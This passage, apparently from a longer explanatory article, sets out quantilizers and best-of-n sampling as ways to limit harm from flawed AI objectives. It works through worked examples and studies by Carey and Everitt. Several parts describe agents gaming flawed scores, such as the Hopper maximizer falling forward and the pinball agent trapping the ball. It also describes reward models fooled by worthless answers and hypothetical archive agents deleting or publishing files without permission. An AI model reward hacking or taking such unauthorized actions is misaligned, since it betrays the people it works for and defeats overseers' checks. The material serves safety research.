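An aspiration applies to averages, so an agent could meet a target of 100 files with a one-in-a-million chance of sorting 100 million. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce the variance of the total. They also describe setting limits on the probabilities of particular events. In the archive, the aspiration might require at least a 0.9 chance that the clutter is removed and at most a 0.0001 chance that the overseers lose something irreplaceable. Deleting without asking carries a 0.001 chance of such a loss, so the agent could do it at most one time in ten. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the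 loss. A hypothesis with credence below 0.0001 couldn't rule anything out by itself. This avoids the veto, but it also means the agent ignores catastrophes it considers very unlikely.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer replaces the threshold with a fraction, q, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It works in four steps:

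1. The designer supplies a base distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.
2. The agent ranks the actions by expected score.
3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined probability under D reaches q.
4. It draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to D.

The kept actions have a combined base probability of q, so the agent divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. If only part of the last action fits, that action gets less, and all lower-ranked actions get 0. Writing Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, this means that

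Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average of c under Q ≤ (1/q) × average of c under D.

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. The proof requires only that the cost c is never negative, so the designer doesn't need to know what the costs are or how large they can get.

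Suppose archivists wipe an entire archive in one session out of a million, at a cost of a million units. A fault in the agent's scores puts wiping at the top of its ranking. With q = 0.01, the results are as follows:

| | Archivists | 0.01-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of wiping the archive | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If the true cost were a trillion, every figure in the last row would be a million times larger, but the quantilizer's would still be 100 times the archivists'. The guarantee limits how much the quantilizer increases risk relative to the base distribution, but it doesn't limit the size of the damage.

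No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee must cover a cost that falls on a single action a and is zero everywhere else. The expected value of that cost stays within 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution D only if the agent chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. The cost could fall on any action, so this limit applies to every action. An agent maximizes its expected score within these limits by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

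The drift penalty in RLHF is weaker in this respect, since it limits only an average over answers.

### Two kinds of limit

A quantilizer limits the effect of a bad ranking of options, whereas a bounded scale protects the ranking itself. Suppose archivists publish a confidential document without permission in one session out of 100,000, and a very unlikely hypothesis gives publishing such an enormous score that, without a bound, it ranks first. A maximizer would publish every time, but a 0.01-quantilizer would publish in at most one session out of 1,000 and take a more ordinary action in the rest. The extreme hypothesis could still determine which ordinary action it took, so the agent might do its job badly.

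A bounded scale would have kept the unlikely hypothesis from outweighing the likely ones when one action was clearly better under them. But it doesn't protect against a harm that the hypotheses leave out, as when the archive agent published documents after it had nearly finished sorting. A quantilizer limits that harm too, if people rarely publish documents in such situations.

The quantilizer gives little protection against a harmful action that people take often. Suppose archivists dealing with old files ask first in 70% of cases, leave the files in 25% and delete them without asking in 5%. With the rescaled scores, deleting ranks first and asking second. The top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore half deleting and half asking, so it deletes half the time. If the original scores measure the real stakes, the archivists' expected loss from deletions is 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 50, and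 the quantilizer's is 500, ten times as much. With q at 0.05 or below, the quantilizer would always delete, because it limits only actions with a base probability below q.

With the original scores, the same 0.1-quantilizer ranks asking highest and always asks. A quantilizer uses only the order of the totals, so multiplying all of them by a thousand changes nothing. But the order still depends on how the designer put the rival hypotheses on a common scale.

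### Hidden benefits and three games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extended the guarantee to cases where the agent's score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Carey treats an action's true result as its explicit score plus a hidden part that averages at least −k over people's demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, it lowers a quantilizer's average result by at most k/q.

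If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee weakens, because large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. The hidden part's shortfall below c is never negative and averages at most c + k in the demonstrations, so it averages at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer. The hidden part therefore averages at least c − (c + k)/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, this bound is −10 when c = 0 and −55 when c = 5.

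When hidden benefits have no upper limit and hidden losses can't exceed a fixed amount, either pure imitation or pure maximization offers the best guarantee. When neither has a limit, only pure imitation offers any guarantee. MIRI similarly notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Approving a medicine, for example, may prevent or cause many deaths. People's good and bad decisions might balance out, but a quantilizer with a flawed score could select mostly the bad ones.

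Carey tested quantilizers in three environments with flawed scores:

- In Mountain Car, the score measured how far right the car was, though the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. An agent trained to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot had to move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
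- In Video Pinball, Carey wanted a high score without one particular trick, which the score didn't penalize. The maximizer used it, trapping the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilizers learned from only those recordings of people playing that scored highest on the flawed measure. By the true measure, they beat the maximizer in all three environments. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly outperformed pure imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part there was never positive. Carey suggests that the theory and the experiments can diverge because the agents learn from only a sample of the base distribution and imitate it imperfectly.

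### Choosing q

A smaller q gives a better expected score but a weaker guarantee against hidden harm. Suppose the actions in the base distribution have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an expected hidden harm of 0.001. Sampling from the best fraction q then gives an average score of 1 − q/2 and an expected hidden harm of at most 0.001/q.

| q | Average score | Hidden cost, at most | Score minus highest hidden cost |
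|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | about 0 |

The best guaranteed result is about 0.955, at a q of roughly 0.045, but the designer must know the hidden cost in the base distribution to find this q. The table also assumes that good actions are common. If only one in a million of a person's attempts would solve a problem, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000 tries on average. Making success likely would require a q close to one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow about a million times the base cost.

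### Long sequences and repeated use

The guarantee can also fail when an agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose an agent makes 20 ordinary yes-or-no choices, and people answer yes or no equally often each time. One combination of answers exposes the whole archive to the public. People would produce that combination about once in a million runs. If a scoring error favours it, an agent that takes the best half of the options at every step will produce it every time. Each answer becomes at most twice as likely, but over 20 steps the doublings multiply to 2^20, about a million.

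If the agent instead ranks complete sequences and draws from the best half, the dangerous combination becomes at most twice as likely. This requires comparing about a million sequences for a 20-step task and far more for longer ones. Quantilizing each step separately is safe when the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step and no step's harm depends on the other choices. The expected total is then at most 1/q times its base value, however many steps there are. But it is hard to know in advance that no combination of individually harmless steps is harmful.

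Even without such combinations, risk accumulates with use. An agent that wipes an archive with probability 0.0001 per session will do so an average of once every 10,000 sessions.

MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if the base distribution makes it very unlikely. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers only when the base distribution gives every option the same probability, so it doesn't apply to a distribution in which seizing resources is rare. Both arguments depend on how people behave. Once archivists routinely hand tasks to AI agents, a quantilizer that imitates them will too, with no guarantee about what those agents do.

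### Corrupted rewards

A reward can also be wrong because a sensor fails or a program contains a bug. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modelled an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Such an agent may prefer a state where the true reward is small but an error makes it appear to be the maximum. They found that traditional reinforcement learning methods do poorly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions and when the agent tries to compensate for the errors.

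Bounding the reward scale helps little, because a false reward can still be the maximum. Suppose 100 states correctly show a reward of 0.9, and in one other state a broken sensor shows 1 when the true reward is 0. A maximizer chooses that last state and gets a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among the 101 states showing at least 0.9 chooses it about 1% of the time, and its true reward averages 0.89.

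Everitt and colleagues conclude that randomization can partially manage corrupted rewards, under some assumptions. In the example, it works because genuine high rewards far outnumber false ones. If there were 100 broken sensors and ten good states, the random choice would pick a broken sensor 91% of the time. Carey notes that Everitt and colleagues analysed quantilization for ergodic problems, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A permanent deletion violates that condition.

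Giving the agent more information can work better. Everitt and colleagues found that richer data, such as observations of human behaviour, can sometimes remove the problem completely when the sensor errors are systematic.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A similar method, best-of-n sampling, is easy to build with language models, because a model trained to imitate human text is already a distribution to sample from. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and a program returns the highest-scoring answer.

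Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n samples. If the model gives answer a with probability D(a), the chance that a appears among them is at most n × D(a). Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely, and the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm is at most n times its value under the model alone. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer, but it selects less exactly, because there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the 100 samples falls in the model's best 1%.

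Squashing a single reward model's scores doesn't affect the choice, because best-of-n uses only their order.

A guarantee that the cost is at most n times the base cost gets weaker as n grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but fools the reward model into giving it the top score of 1. The other answers have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them correctly.

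| Number of samples, n | Average score from reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

True quality peaks at about 30 samples and then falls, because the program finds a worthless answer increasingly often. The scores stay between 0 and 1 throughout. A 0.01-quantilizer would average about 0.90 here, almost the same as best-of-100.

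*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by this pattern for methods that select among sampled answers. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of n, the true reward falls while the reward model's score and the divergence from the original model keep rising.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an ideal n can be optimal, but only under demanding conditions on how well the original model covers good answers, and that it suffers from reward hacking when n is large. The paper proposes an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which treats uncertain scores pessimistically and uses rejection sampling, accepting or rejecting each sampled answer with a calculated probability. Its performance is provably optimal and doesn't get worse as the number of samples increases, so an engineer who doesn't know the ideal n in advance no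 longer risks overshooting it.
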